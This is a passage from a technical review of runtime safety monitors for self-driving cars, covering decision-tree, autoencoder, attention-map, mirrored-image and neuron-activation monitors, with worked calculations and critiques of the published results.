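A learning algorithm can choose only from recorded features. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes using hazard analysis to find candidate features. Its example is automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself from a drop-off point to a parking space and, while moving, must not hit a pedestrian.

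The analysis starts with a hazard, such as failure to detect an object, and identifies the events that lead to it and those that follow. A fault tree then breaks each event into causes, joined by "and" or "or", down to conditions that a car could measure. For the detection step, these include rain, fog, snow, lighting, the angle of the sun, the car's speed and the curvature of the road. For the braking step, they also include a wet, snow-covered or sandy surface. Each condition gets a unit and limits. Fog, for instance, is measured as visibility in metres, with one level running from 60 to 244.

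A decision tree then refines the limits using simulated runs, but the refined rules that Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance print warrant scepticism. Under one combination of lighting, visibility and sun angle, a rule places every speed above 43.79 km/h outside the operational design domain. Another rule for the same combination places speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it if the rain is not too heavy, so the two rules contradict each other for a car at 60 km/h in dry weather. In heavier rain, the rules place visibility of up to about 2,600 metres inside the domain and clearer air outside it, which looks like an accident of the simulated sample. An engineer can find such oddities because the features have plain meanings.

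### A lane feature, present and absent

Cluitmans's thesis shows how much a learning procedure's performance can depend on the features and scenes. A simulated car drives near a parked car, and the monitor must predict a collision. The driver is a simple lane-keeping program, not a neural network, and the fallback is to brake. Each window contains 5 steps, and the horizon is 10 steps, or 1 second. Cluitmans trained a decision tree for 50 rounds, with 2,000 new runs in each round.

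The basic inputs were the distances to the parked car from the front left and front right corners, the closing speeds at both corners, and the steering angle. The first scenario added a feature for whether the two cars were in the same lane. Under a rule specific to this scenario, the cars eventually collided if and only if they were in the same lane, so the added feature determined whether they would collide and the tree needed only one split. No collisions occurred with the monitor active. Cluitmans treats this scenario as a proof of concept, and the result doesn't support much more than that.

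In the second scenario, Cluitmans removed the lane feature and the special rule, placed the cars more loosely and allowed the driving car to stray into another lane. The tree grew from 133 to 213 nodes over the 50 rounds. About 70 of the new nodes appeared at round 19, around the time the collision rate dropped to almost zero. In the third scenario, the car pulled out from a parking place behind the parked car, which requires much more steering. The tree grew from 213 to 415 nodes, and in some rounds the monitor raised an alert in almost every run.

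The final monitors gave these results:

| Scenario | Runs with a collision, no monitor | Runs with a collision, final monitor | Runs with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-lane feature, special rule | 27.40% | 0% | 27.40% |
| No lane feature, looser placement | 38.40% | 2.50% | 40.15% |
| Pulling out of a parking place | 35.48% | 5.40% | 74.13% |

We can estimate from the table how many alerts were unnecessary. In the third scenario, 35.48% of runs would have ended in a collision without the monitor, and 5.40% still did with it. If braking caused no new collisions, the monitor raised a needed alert in 30.08% to 35.48% of all runs and an unnecessary one in 39% to 44%. The same calculation for the second scenario gives unnecessary alerts in only 2% to 4% of runs.

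The lane feature and the scenario changed together, so the difference between the first two scenarios cannot be attributed to the feature alone. Two more experiments would separate their effects, one running the first scenario without the lane feature and the other running the second scenario with the feature restored.

There is a reason to expect the feature to matter, however. Treat the parked car as a point, and let the two sensors be w metres apart. The point's sideways offset is then

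x = (d_left² − d_right²) / 2w

With sensors 1.6 metres apart and distances of 20.10 and 20.00 metres, the parked car is 1.25 metres to the right. The inputs contain this information, but the tree can compare only one input with one threshold at a time, so it cannot subtract one distance from the other. A difference of 0.10 metres between the sensors means an offset of 1.25 metres when the parked car is 20 metres away, and about half that at 10 metres, so the tree has to cut the distances into many small ranges. A filter that computed x would replace much of this with a single split. Cluitmans makes the same general point about distance and closing speed, which are also numerically related.

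Even with x, the monitor would need the shape of the road to determine which lane the parked car is in. On a bend, a car straight ahead may be in the next lane, and one well to the side may be in the same lane as the self-driving car.

### Positions measured from the lane

*Drive the Thoughts* tested what road geometry adds to a monitor that checks whether a planned trajectory matches its written description. A scene unlike anything in the training data raises no alert if the two match. The driving model was NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, which plans 6.4 seconds ahead. A second model, the judge, scored how well each trajectory matched its description on a scale from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 raised an alert.

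In one version, the judge received raw waypoints, which are positions measured from the straight line the car was pointing along at the start. These positions are misleading on a bend. A car that drives 96 metres around a curve of 700-metre radius ends about 6.6 metres to the side of that line, nearly two lane widths, without leaving its lane.

The other version added positions relative to the lane. A program uses a detailed map to list the routes the car could follow and selects the one with the smallest sum of squared sideways distances from the planned trajectory. It then measures the trajectory from the centre of that lane. In one case, the description was of a small move to the left around a rubbish bin, but the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the initial line, and the judge flagged a mismatch when given raw waypoints. The lane itself curved right, however, and relative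 to its centre the car moved from 0.96 metres on the right to 0.54 metres on the left, as described.

Human annotators had marked 26 of 100 plans as inconsistent with their descriptions. Two of the four judges did as follows:

| Judge | Input | Inconsistent plans flagged (of 26) | Consistent plans flagged (of 74) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Raw waypoints | 22 | 28 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | With lane-relative positions | 23 | 16 | 0.71 |
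| Claude Opus 5.5 | Raw waypoints | 18 | 15 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | With lane-relative positions | 21 | 4 | 0.82 |

With lane-relative positions, Qwen3.5-4B, which has only 4 billion parameters, scored 0.71, higher than the 0.61 that Claude Opus 5.5, a frontier model, scored with raw waypoints. It caught 23 inconsistent plans instead of 18, with almost the same number of false flags. The other two judges also improved. Part of the gain may come from the instructions, because the lane-relative version also had its own scoring guide and worked examples.

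The test covered only the 100 plans, out of an original 150, whose descriptions the annotators judged reliable. They rejected the other 50, mostly because the description mentioned something that the camera images did not support. A working monitor would have to find those unreliable descriptions by itself. The results for detecting unsafe plans are more mixed. With lane-relative positions, every judge flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe plans, but even Claude Opus 5.5 also flagged 18 of the 91 safe ones. On 15 further unsafe plans from hazardous scenes, lane-relative positions gave no clear advantage.

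The choice of route could also hide some errors. Suppose the description has the car staying on the main road, but the trajectory takes a shallow exit. The exit lane fits the trajectory best, so the car appears centred in its lane. The judge also receives the route's change of heading, which should reveal a sharp turn but might not reveal a gentle one.

### Driveways and roads

In this invented case, the lane-following car drives along a residential street with a monitor that should warn before junctions. The monitor receives the car's speed, the time of day and the length of any gap in the kerb ahead, measured by a laser scanner. A driveway and a narrow side road both leave a gap of 5 metres. The network handles driveways, but at the side roads its estimate follows the kerb round the corner and the car leaves its lane.

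Suppose the training data contain 1,000 windows with identical features, of which 900 precede harmless driveways and 100 precede dangerous junctions. A fixed rule must treat them all alike, so it either raises 900 false alerts or misses 100 hazards. Deciding each case by coin toss gives about 450 false alerts and 50 missed hazards, which is just the average of those two outcomes.

The monitor's error depends on how training weights missed hazards against false alerts. If both count equally, the monitor follows the more common case, so it treats junctions as driveways and raises no alert. If a missed hazard counts more than nine times as much as a false alert, it treats driveways as junctions. In a car travelling at 50 km/h past a driveway every 20 metres, it would then raise an alert about every one and a half seconds.

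More data of the same kind would not help the builder tell which windows precede a junction. It would only make the estimate of their proportion, 10%, more precise. The estimate would be accurate to within about 2 percentage points with 1,000 windows and 0.2 with 100,000. A larger neural network would not help either, because identical inputs give identical outputs.

Retraining on mistakes can make the monitor switch back and forth between raising alerts and not raising them. Suppose each round tests the monitor on 1,000 fresh windows like these and adds only its mistakes to the training data, and the monitor follows the majority label in that data. At first it raises no alerts, so each round adds 100 missed hazards. After nine rounds, the data contain 1,000 unsafe windows and 900 safe ones, and the monitor begins to raise alerts. The next round adds 900 safe windows that triggered false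 alerts, and the monitor switches back. A similar effect may have contributed to the unstable alert rate in Cluitmans's third scenario, though Cluitmans attributes it to overfitting, which means fitting accidental details of the training data.

If the monitor also has a map feature that correctly distinguishes driveways from junctions 95% of the time, it can raise an alert whenever the map indicates a junction. The map marks 45 of the 900 driveways as junctions, which causes 45 false alerts, and 5 of the 100 junctions as driveways, so the monitor misses 5 hazards. Of the monitor's 140 alerts, 95 (68%) are correct, compared with 10% if it raised an alert every time.

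The fewest mistakes that any rule can make, when both kinds count equally, is

Σ min(number of safe windows, number of unsafe windows)

summed over each distinct set of inputs. Before the map there is one set, with a minimum of 100. Afterwards there are two, with minimums of 45 and 5, so the total falls to 50. A builder can compute this figure from labelled data before training anything, and if it is too high, the remedy is another feature.

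An overall accuracy of 95% doesn't show how many hazards the monitor will miss, so the builder has to measure the map's accuracy separately for driveways and junctions. A map that identifies every driveway correctly but only half the junctions is also right in 950 of the 1,000 cases. With that map, the monitor would give no false alerts but miss 50 hazards. Such a map is plausible because a new side road may be missing from it.

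### Contradictory labels

The learning program would receive the 1,000 windows with contradictory labels, which make some learning methods behave unpredictably. Torfah and colleagues therefore suggest a step before training that they call disambiguation, which can follow either of two rules.

The conservative rule labels a window unsafe if any identical window is unsafe. In the example, it labels all 1,000 windows unsafe, so the monitor gives 900 false alerts. The rule agrees with the formal definition of the operational design domain in the previous section, which, as Cluitmans notes, requires an alert even if only 0.1% of continuations end in a violation. A monitor can therefore meet that definition perfectly and still give so many false alerts that it is intolerable to drive with.

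Under the conservative rule, more simulation also leads to more alerts, even though the road is no more dangerous. If each repetition of a window has a 0.1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation is about 10% in 100 repetitions and over 99% in 5,000.

The averaging rule uses each run's safety score (0.85 metres minus the largest cross-track error). Suppose the driveway runs score 0.55 and the junction runs score −0.35. The average is 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × (−0.35) = 0.46, so every window is labelled safe and the monitor misses 100 hazards. If the car strayed 6 metres at each junction, the score there would be −5.15, the average would be about −0.02, and every window would be labelled unsafe. Averaging therefore reflects how severe the failures are, but it still gives driveways and junctions the same label.

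A builder can instead keep the 10% as an estimate of risk and have the car respond mildly. Emergency braking at every gap in the kerb would be unreasonable, but slowing a little might be acceptable.

Exact duplicates are common only when the features take few values. With finely measured distances, nearly every window is unique, which hides the contradictions. The tree may then separate a driveway from a junction because one run took place at 14:03 and the other at 14:07. Rounding the features reveals the contradictions, but rounding too coarsely can merge scenes that differ. In Cluitmans's second scenario, many of the groups near the bottom of the tree still contained both safe and unsafe windows.

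The experiment itself can also create contradictory labels. In the simulator that Cluitmans used, colliding cars passed through each other, so they might be apart again ten steps after an impact, and the window would count as safe. Cluitmans fixed this by making the driving car stop immediately on contact. Braking is harder to deal with. In later rounds, the car braked at each alert, and if it stopped in time, the recording contained an alert with no collision after it, which the thesis defines as a false alert. A window labelled unsafe in the first round could then be labelled safe in a later one because the braking had worked. Replaying the run with the monitor off would settle the label, but the simulated driver made random choices, and after an alert these no longer matched between runs.

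### What maps, longer windows and other sensors cost

A map can show a junction before any sensor on the car detects it, but the car must know its own position to use the map. At 20 metres per second, an error of 10 metres along the road shifts an alert by half a second. An error of 1 metre sideways would have spoiled the lane-relative measurement in the rubbish-bin case, where the whole move was 1.5 metres. *Drive the Thoughts* took its maps from the simulator and assumed that a real car would also have detailed maps.

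Longer windows help if something in the recent past distinguishes the scenes. Suppose a warning sign stands 100 metres before each junction and none stands before driveways. The alert has to come 50 metres before the junction, which at 20 metres per second is 2.5 seconds after the car passes the sign. A window of 5 quarter-second steps no longer contains the sign, but a window of 11 does. With five features per step, the longer window increases the monitor's input from 25 numbers to 55, which gives the tree more opportunities to split on coincidences. A filter can distinguish the scenes with one extra number, the distance since the last warning sign. Torfah and colleagues recommend this kind of summary to make up for events that have dropped out of the window.

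A monitor can also wait for repeated evidence. On 92 plans with enough history, *Drive the Thoughts* required the small judge to flag two consecutive plans before raising an alert. The share of correct alerts rose from 58% to 88%, but the share of inconsistent plans detected fell from 88% to 60%.

A more basic problem with the small judge is that it took about 30 seconds per verdict, while the driving model produced ten plans a second. A different kind of judge, which returns probabilities instead of text, took about 0.1 seconds but scored an F1 of only 0.65 with lane-relative positions.

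Other sensors can supply facts missing from both the map and the car's own motion. A judge can't check a description such as "keep distance" from lane-relative positions alone, because they leave out the vehicle in front. Cheng and colleagues' monitor fills this gap by also receiving the predicted paths of other road users. But the list of road users comes from the driving system's own perception, so if that system misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian is also missing from the monitor's input.

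Suppose the car in the driveway example gets a second source that is also right 95% of the time and whose errors are independent of the map's. If the monitor alerts when either source indicates a junction, it misses almost no hazards but gives about 88 false alerts. If it alerts only when both indicate a junction, it gives about 2 false alerts and misses about 10 hazards. The second source helps less if it and the map both fail at newly built junctions.

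Torfah and colleagues point out that more inputs also make a monitor harder to inspect. Cluitmans used only five features and five-step windows in the second and third scenarios, yet the resulting trees were too large to print legibly in the thesis.

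## Closed-loop tests of monitors that are not trained on failures

Most of the monitors described so far were trained on labelled failures. A builder who has none can train a monitor on normal driving or write a rule that a sound network should always satisfy. Researchers have tested three tools of this kind, SelfOracle (2020), ThirdEye (2022) and MarMot (2023), on networks that steered a vehicle until it left the road or hit something. The alerts did not affect the driving, so these tests show whether a warning came early enough, but not whether the car could have used it.

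### Rebuilding the camera image

Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested SelfOracle on three networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering angle. The networks learned from 124,638 images of human driving on three sunny tracks in Udacity's simulator. SelfOracle trains an autoencoder, the image-rebuilding network described in the first section, on the same sunny driving.

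The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the pixel values of the original image and the rebuilt one. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a rebuilt image with every value off by 0.2 has an error of 0.04.

The builder then needs a threshold. Very high errors are rare in normal driving, so above a certain point the training data contain none at all, and simple counting would put the false-alert rate there at zero. Stocco and colleagues therefore fit a gamma distribution, a curve for positive quantities with a long upper tail:

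f(x) = β^α x^(α−1) e^(−βx) / Γ(α)

For one network's images, the best fit was α = 15 and β = 392, giving an average error (α/β) of about 0.038. The builder chooses a tolerable false-alert rate and sets the threshold so that, under the fitted curve, errors exceed it at that rate. A 1% false-alert rate gives a threshold of about 0.065, and a 5% rate gives about 0.056.

SelfOracle averages the error over the last few images before comparing it with the threshold. If five images have errors of 0.04, 0.05, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.05, the third would trigger an alert by itself, but the average is 0.054, below the 1% setting's threshold of 0.065, so the monitor raises no alert. In thickening fog the errors might be 0.06, 0.07, 0.07, 0.08 and 0.08, which average 0.072 and trigger an alert. Averaging also delays alerts. If the error jumps from 0.04 to 0.08 and stays there, the average passes 0.065 only on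 the fourth image at 0.08, about 0.3 seconds after the first at 10 images a second.

### Unfamiliar weather and real failures

The researchers ran 72 simulations of two laps each. Every network drove every track in sunshine and in seven disturbed conditions, which combined rain, snow, fog and a day-night cycle. The disturbances grew and faded over 60 seconds. An alert counted as a detection only if it came in a window of about 3 seconds that ended more than 4 seconds before the failure. The best autoencoder did as follows:

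| Tolerated false-alert rate | Windows before a failure with an alert | False alerts in sunshine | False alerts in disturbed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 405 of 526 (77%) | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 294 of 526 (56%) | 0.2% | 5.2% |

In sunshine, the fitted curve predicted the false-alert rate well. At the stricter 1% setting, the rate was lower than planned, perhaps because the curve describes single images while the threshold applies to averages, which vary less. At the looser setting, false alerts occurred in 4.6% of three-second windows, or roughly 55 times per hour of good weather, compared with two or three times per hour at the 1% setting.

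At the looser setting, the false-alert rate more than doubled in rain, fog and darkness, where 1,027 of the 1,432 alerts were false. Light rain makes an image unfamiliar, but the networks often drove through it without trouble. This is the billboard problem from the first section, and Cheng and colleagues' autoencoder still had it in 2026.

Stocco and colleagues report warnings up to six seconds ahead and were surprised that detection hardly fell when they required earlier warnings. They attribute this to the weather building up gradually, which made the images unfamiliar long before the car left the road. SelfOracle may therefore have been detecting heavy rain rather than a bend that the network could not manage in heavy rain. To warn a car before a particular junction, a monitor would need to detect that more specific kind of hazard.

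An autoencoder can also rebuild images too well to be a useful monitor. One convolutional variant gave an alert in only 19 of the 526 windows at the 5% setting. In *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Tonella explain that, in general, an autoencoder with a large compressed representation may rebuild even unfamiliar scenes well and miss failures, while one with a very small representation rebuilds even normal scenes badly.

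Stocco and Tonella trace many of SelfOracle's false alerts to an imbalance in the training images. For example, a bridge that the car crosses in a few seconds of each lap contributes few images, so the autoencoder may rebuild it badly even in sunshine. They therefore measure how well the car drives after an alert. If the cross-track error stays small, their program treats the alert as false and retrains the autoencoder with extra weight on such images, without manual labeling. They report a large drop in false alerts in the Udacity simulator with no loss of failure prediction. However, if a car happens to hold its lane through light fog on a straight road, the retrained monitor may treat light fog as normal and fail to warn when the next foggy stretch contains a bend.

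### Attention maps

An autoencoder that receives only the camera image cannot detect a fault in the driving network. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a badly trained network missed a right-hand bend in sunshine and drove straight off the road. The scene was familiar, so SelfOracle's error rose only after the car had left the track, when the camera showed something new.

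To find which pixels the network is using, ThirdEye computes the derivative of the steering angle with respect to each pixel. This measures how strongly a slight change in that pixel would change the angle. The derivatives fluctuate a lot, so the tool adds random noise to the image 20 times and averages the results to produce an attention map. In normal driving, the map is bright along the two edges of the road. In the paper's example from a few seconds before a failure, much of the brightness has moved to the background.

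The researchers tried three ways of turning a map into a single score: its average brightness, its change since the previous map, and the error of an autoencoder that rebuilds maps instead of photographs. They fitted a gamma distribution, as for SelfOracle, and set the threshold for a 5% false-alert rate in normal driving. Each decision used the highest score within one second.

The test used DAVE-2, a steering network published by Nvidia and one of the three in the SelfOracle study, again in the Udacity simulator. It included 349 failures. About a third came from weather and darkness, and the rest from 20 networks that the researchers had chosen for deliberate flaws in their training, such as wrong labels. The table gives the share of failures for which each monitor raised an alert in a one-second window 1, 2 or 3 seconds before the failure, averaged over the groups of tests. The ThirdEye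 figures use the change between maps, one of its two best-performing scores.

| Monitor | 1 s ahead | 2 s ahead | 3 s ahead | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 100% | 99% | 98% | 44% |
| SelfOracle, highest score in the window | 96% | 87% | 75% | 31% |
| SelfOracle, average score in the window | 79% | 56% | 48% | 18% |

The simulated car drove at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second). With the braking figures from the first section, it could stop in about 25 metres, so an alert 2 seconds ahead would be enough. Part of ThirdEye's lead over the original SelfOracle comes from taking the highest score in the window instead of the average, a change unrelated to attention. The same change raised SelfOracle's own detection rate from 61% to 86% overall.

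It is unclear how often a driver would hear a needless warning. The researchers set the threshold to give a 5% rate of false alerts, but they do not report a measured rate. They also say in one place that they counted false alerts in normal driving, and in another that they measured precision (the share of alerts that are correct) in disturbed conditions.

Stocco and colleagues report that ThirdEye's F3 score in severe weather was 142% higher than SelfOracle's, but this comparison also deserves some caution. F3 combines precision P and detection rate R as 10PR/(9P + R). The comparison uses an F3 of 33% for SelfOracle, whereas SelfOracle's published precision of 23% and detection rate of 87% would give about 68%. Averaging over several weather conditions could explain some of this discrepancy, but the detection rates, 100% for ThirdEye and 87% for SelfOracle, suggest a smaller advantage.

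ThirdEye detected every failure of the flawed networks, but the researchers had set its threshold using the sound version of DAVE-2. A difficult bend could have triggered the alerts, but so could the mere change of network. A manufacturer would set the threshold on the network it ships, so any flaw already present would count as normal. Distinguishing the two causes requires tests on flawed networks that nevertheless stay on the road, and the next tool's developers ran some.

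### Mirrored images

MarMot (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, *MARMOT*, 2023) uses five changes to the image that should affect the steering in a known way. Making the image slightly darker, noisier or blurrier, or changing its contrast, should leave the steering almost unchanged, while mirroring it should reverse the steering. The monitor feeds the changed image to the driving network as a second input but never uses the resulting output to steer the car.

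Count steering to the right as positive. If s is the angle for the original image and m the angle for the mirrored one, the score is

u = |−s − m|

Suppose the network steers 8 degrees left into a bend, so s = −8. For the mirrored bend it should steer 8 degrees right. If it gives 7.5, the score is 0.5. If it gives 2, the score is 6. Ayerdi and colleagues set the threshold 10% above the highest score in a set of normal laps. If that was 4, the threshold is 4.4 and a score of 6 triggers an alert. (The tool also combines the last ten scores and gives the recent ones more weight, which this example leaves out.)

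The check works in some of the situations where a lane-following network has difficulty. At an unmarked fork, a network that tends to go right steers 10 degrees right. The mirrored image also shows a fork, so the network steers 10 degrees right again and the score is 20. The check doesn't help with the reflected strip on wet asphalt from the first section. If the network mistakes the strip for the lane marking, it will probably follow the mirrored strip too, so the two wrong answers will agree.

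Mirroring also requires left and right to be interchangeable. The camera must sit in the middle of the car, and the researchers exclude overtaking because it is usually allowed on one side only. On an ordinary two-lane road, a mirrored image would show the car on the wrong side of the road and oncoming traffic on the opposite side from usual, a scene that may not appear in the network's training data.

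### The rover

Ayerdi and colleagues tested MarMot in the simulator and on a small four-wheeled robot, the LeoRover. The rover follows a road marked with coloured tape on an indoor floor at up to 0.4 metres per second. They recorded 182 runs that ended off the track. In 104 of them, software added fog, noise or a similar filter to the camera image. In 18, the researchers altered the room, for instance by covering the tape, shining a torch, placing an obstacle or adding a fork. The other 60 used badly trained networks.

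They also recorded milder versions of the same disturbances in which the rover stayed on the track. The counts below follow from the published rates for the mirrored image, which was the best of the five changes at detecting failures on the rover:

| Disturbance | Runs off the track with an alert | Runs on the track with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered images | 52 of 104 | 15 of 52 |
| Changes to the room | 9 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
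| Badly trained network | 60 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| None | – | 3 of 65 |

All three false alerts in undisturbed driving occurred on the second circuit. The threshold was set using laps on the first circuit, which was in the same room.

The results for badly trained networks help answer the question that ThirdEye left open. MarMot gave an alert in 23 of the 60 laps that such networks completed safely, so its alerts partly reflected a difference from the sound network. But every failed run scored higher than every safe one (an AUROC of 1), so a higher threshold would have separated them completely, although nobody could have chosen that threshold from normal driving alone.

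The AUROC for telling harmful image filters from harmless ones was 0.86 on the second circuit but 0.40 on the first, which is worse than guessing. Run length may be part of the reason. The rover left the first circuit about 7 seconds after a harmful filter began, whereas a harmless lap lasted about 20 seconds, so the score had more time to peak.

Lead time differed in the same way. Detection of filtered images and changes to the room fell sharply if an alert had to come one or two seconds before the rover left the track. Badly trained networks drove for 20 to 40 seconds on average before they failed, and requiring an alert 4 seconds ahead made almost no difference to detecting them.

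In the same study, Ayerdi and colleagues re-ran SelfOracle and two other monitors. One, the method from the first section that randomly switches off parts of the network, missed all 122 of the rover's failures with an outside cause and detected 25 of the 60 caused by bad training. The other, an ensemble of ten separately trained networks that raises an alert when they disagree, detected about a third of the failures from filtered images and 2 of the 18 from changes to the room. They did not test ThirdEye. They object to how much computation it needs, since it runs the network many times for each image, while MarMot needs one extra run.

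The monitors ranked differently in the simulator. SelfOracle detected all 65 failures caused by weather or darkness, while the mirrored image detected 54%. For 180 failures of badly trained networks, the contrast change detected 88%, SelfOracle 79% and the mirrored image 43%. The rover results would therefore have been a poor reason to choose the mirrored image for the simulator. SelfOracle's measured false-alert rate, 17% of normal laps, is probably lower than it would be on new laps, because its autoencoder was trained on images from the laps used in the test.

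### Predicting a breach of the rule

All three tools check whether something about the image or the network's response is abnormal. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, argue that this is the wrong thing to check. They trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed gravity and the pole's length and weight. In many of these settings, the motion was very unlike anything in training, but the pole stayed up.

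The monitor forecasts where the vehicle and its surroundings will be over the next five steps and measures the smallest gap to any obstacle. Suppose the vehicle must stay at least 0.3 metres from obstacles and the forecast gap is 0.45 metres, which leaves 0.15 metres to spare. The monitor raises an alert if this spare distance is less than an adjustable safety margin. If recent forecasts have overestimated the gap, the monitor increases the margin, perhaps from 0.10 to 0.20 metres, and the same forecast now triggers an alert. An unfamiliar billboard triggers an alert only if it makes the forecasts worse.

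The adjustment aims to limit forecasts that are too optimistic by more than the margin to 10% of steps. The monitor sets its margin from the errors of past forecasts, and δ, initially 0.1, is the share of those errors allowed to exceed the margin. Each forecast that falls outside the margin lowers δ by 0.0045, and each one within it raises δ by 0.0005, so nine good forecasts offset one bad one. This works for any kind of unfamiliar input, but only on average over time. For a run of 200 steps, the formula that Lin and colleagues prove allows about 20% of forecasts to fall outside the margin, and these could all occur at the same corner.

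If the margin grew after every bad forecast, the monitor would soon alert constantly. The monitor therefore saves the stretches it forecast badly, and the researchers train additional forecasters on them. This training can give extra weight to runs that ended in a crash, so the method does learn from failures, although a rule triggers the alert.

Lin and colleagues tested their method on two simulated cars. One drove round a square corridor with four right-angle turns while parts of its laser scanner failed or returned noise. The other was trained on a track with one other vehicle, then tested with up to five. In the corridor, with five laser rays missing, forecasting without any margin detected only 48% of upcoming collisions. They report that their full method detected more than the alternatives in nearly all cases. An alert could come at most five steps ahead.

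The monitor also received the exact positions of the car, the walls and the other vehicles. This separates predicting danger from perceiving the road, which is reasonable in research. The lane-following car from the first section could not use the monitor unmodified, because its only estimate of its position in the lane comes from the network that might be wrong.

### Errors that add up, and images from a simulator

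A network's average error on still images is a poor guide to where a car will end up. Suppose one network points the car 1 degree left of the lane's direction for several seconds, and another alternates between 1 degree left and 1 degree right with each image. Both get the same score on a set of photographs, but at 20 metres per second the first car drifts sideways by 0.35 metres every second and leaves its 0.85-metre margin after about two and a half seconds, while the second hardly moves from the centre.

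Stocco and Tonella argue for testing with the network driving the car, because individual predictions don't show whether the car will correct small errors or the errors will accumulate. A drifting car also produces camera views from the edge of the lane, which are scarce in recordings of competent human drivers. The recorded road images that Udacity publishes contain no crashes and no cars leaving the road, so Stocco and colleagues could not have measured failure prediction on them.

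Nearly all these failures happened in computer-generated scenes, which limits the evidence. The SelfOracle study defends simulation by citing earlier work in which driving networks made errors of similar size on simulated and real images. That work supports simulated tests of autoencoders less strongly, because reconstruction error includes fine detail, such as the texture of a hedge, that a driving network can ignore.

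When Ayerdi and colleagues ran SelfOracle's best autoencoder, it detected every weather failure in the simulator but only about 10% of the rover's failures from filtered images or changes to the room. The convolutional variant, the worst performer in 2020, was the best of the four on the rover, but it detected no more than 27% of either kind of failure. Real images may be one cause of the lower detection rates, but the rover's disturbances were also more abrupt, its driving network was different, and it drove on circuits that the autoencoder had not seen, whereas the simulated car was tested on its training track. Running the same circuit and disturbances with the rover and in a simulator would show how much the images alone matter.

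Refitting an autoencoder and its threshold requires no labels, so a manufacturer can do it on ordinary road footage and count the false alerts there. The manufacturer would still need failures on real roads to measure how many failures the monitor detects.

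## Tests on recorded images and sensor data

Recorded drives contain few crashes, but networks make many mistakes on them. Researchers can find these mistakes by comparing a network's output with labels that people have added by hand to large collections of road photographs and laser scans, then check whether a monitor raised an alert. In most of these tests, the network classifies or locates objects but does not steer a car. The tests provide thousands of real examples, though a given mistake might not have mattered to a moving car.

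### Patterns of active neurons

Many networks use an operation called ReLU, which replaces a neuron's negative values with zero, so each neuron is either on (positive) or off (zero). In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) built a monitor from these on/off patterns. After training the network, they ran the training images through it and, for each class, stored the pattern of one layer near the output for every image the network classified correctly. During driving, the monitor compares a new image's pattern with those stored for the class the network has chosen, and raises an alert if the new pattern differs from all of them by more than a set number of neurons.

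Suppose the layer has five neurons, and the correctly classified stop signs produced only two patterns, 11010 and 11011. A new image that the network calls a stop sign gives the values 2.1, 0, 0.4, 1.7 and 0, so its pattern is 10110. This differs from 11010 at the second and third neurons, and from 11011 at the second, third and fifth, so the smallest difference is 2. The monitor raises an alert unless the builder tolerates a difference of at least two neurons.

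The tolerance must be chosen carefully, because even a small one can make the monitor accept most patterns. In the example, the five neurons have 32 possible patterns. The monitor accepts 2 of them with no tolerance, 10 with a tolerance of one, and 22 with a tolerance of two.

The monitor stores the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no questions, one per neuron, so a lookup takes at most one step per neuron. These diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons, so for larger layers the monitor includes only the neurons that most influence the class in question.

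The best-known result comes from a collection of German traffic signs with 43 classes. The researchers built a monitor for the stop sign alone, using a quarter of the 84 neurons in a layer. With a tolerance of three neurons, it raised alerts on 4.58% of images, and the network had misclassified 54.54% of those. The paper gives only percentages, but at all four tolerances they fit a set of 240 images:

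| Neurons allowed to differ | Alerts | Alerts on misclassified images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 8 |
| 1 | 36 | 7 |
| 2 | 17 | 7 |
| 3 | 11 | 6 |

If that reading is right, the 54.54% is 6 alerts out of 11. That is too few for a precise estimate, and the true share probably lies between 23% and 83%. The network's overall error rate was about 3%, so an alert was still informative.

A second experiment, on handwritten digits, has nothing to do with roads but is much larger. The network misclassified 119 of 10,000 images. With no tolerance, 766 alerts caught 82 of these errors. With a tolerance of two neurons, 60 alerts caught 19. The share of alerts that were correct rose from 11% to 32%, while the share of errors detected fell from 69% to 16%. A high proportion of correct alerts can therefore hide a great many missed errors. (The next section covers a version of this monitor with a mathematical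 guarantee.)

### Intervals, and several boxes per class

An on/off pattern does not distinguish a neuron at 0.1 from the same neuron at 9. The interval monitors described in the first section keep more information about the neuron's value because they record each neuron's range, but they miss unusual combinations of values that are each within range.

*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) reduces this weakness by giving each class its own ranges and then splitting the class into groups. Suppose two neurons have values near 2 and 8 for stop signs by day, and near 8 and 2 for stop signs at night. With one range per neuron for the whole class, both ranges run from 2 to 8, so the monitor also accepts 8 and 8, which no stop sign produced. Separate ranges for each group form two small boxes that exclude this pair. A standard clustering method finds the groups, adding more until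 another brings little improvement.

In the paper's worked example, training images of one class produce values between 0.30 and 0.52 in the first neuron and between 0.45 and 0.51 in the second. If the network assigns a new image to that class but the neurons' values are 0.45 and 0.30, the interval monitor raises an alert because the second value is below its range. An on/off monitor would not raise an alert, because both neurons are on, as they were in training.

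The researchers trained networks on some of the classes in each collection, including one of German traffic signs, and used the remaining classes as unfamiliar inputs. The interval monitor checked an image in less than a millisecond on a laptop, even when it monitored several layers, whereas the on/off method ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons. The traffic signs were harder for the interval monitor than the other collections because each class had fewer than 1,000 training images, too few for the boxes to grow to their full size. The researchers widened the boxes by 10% to compensate.

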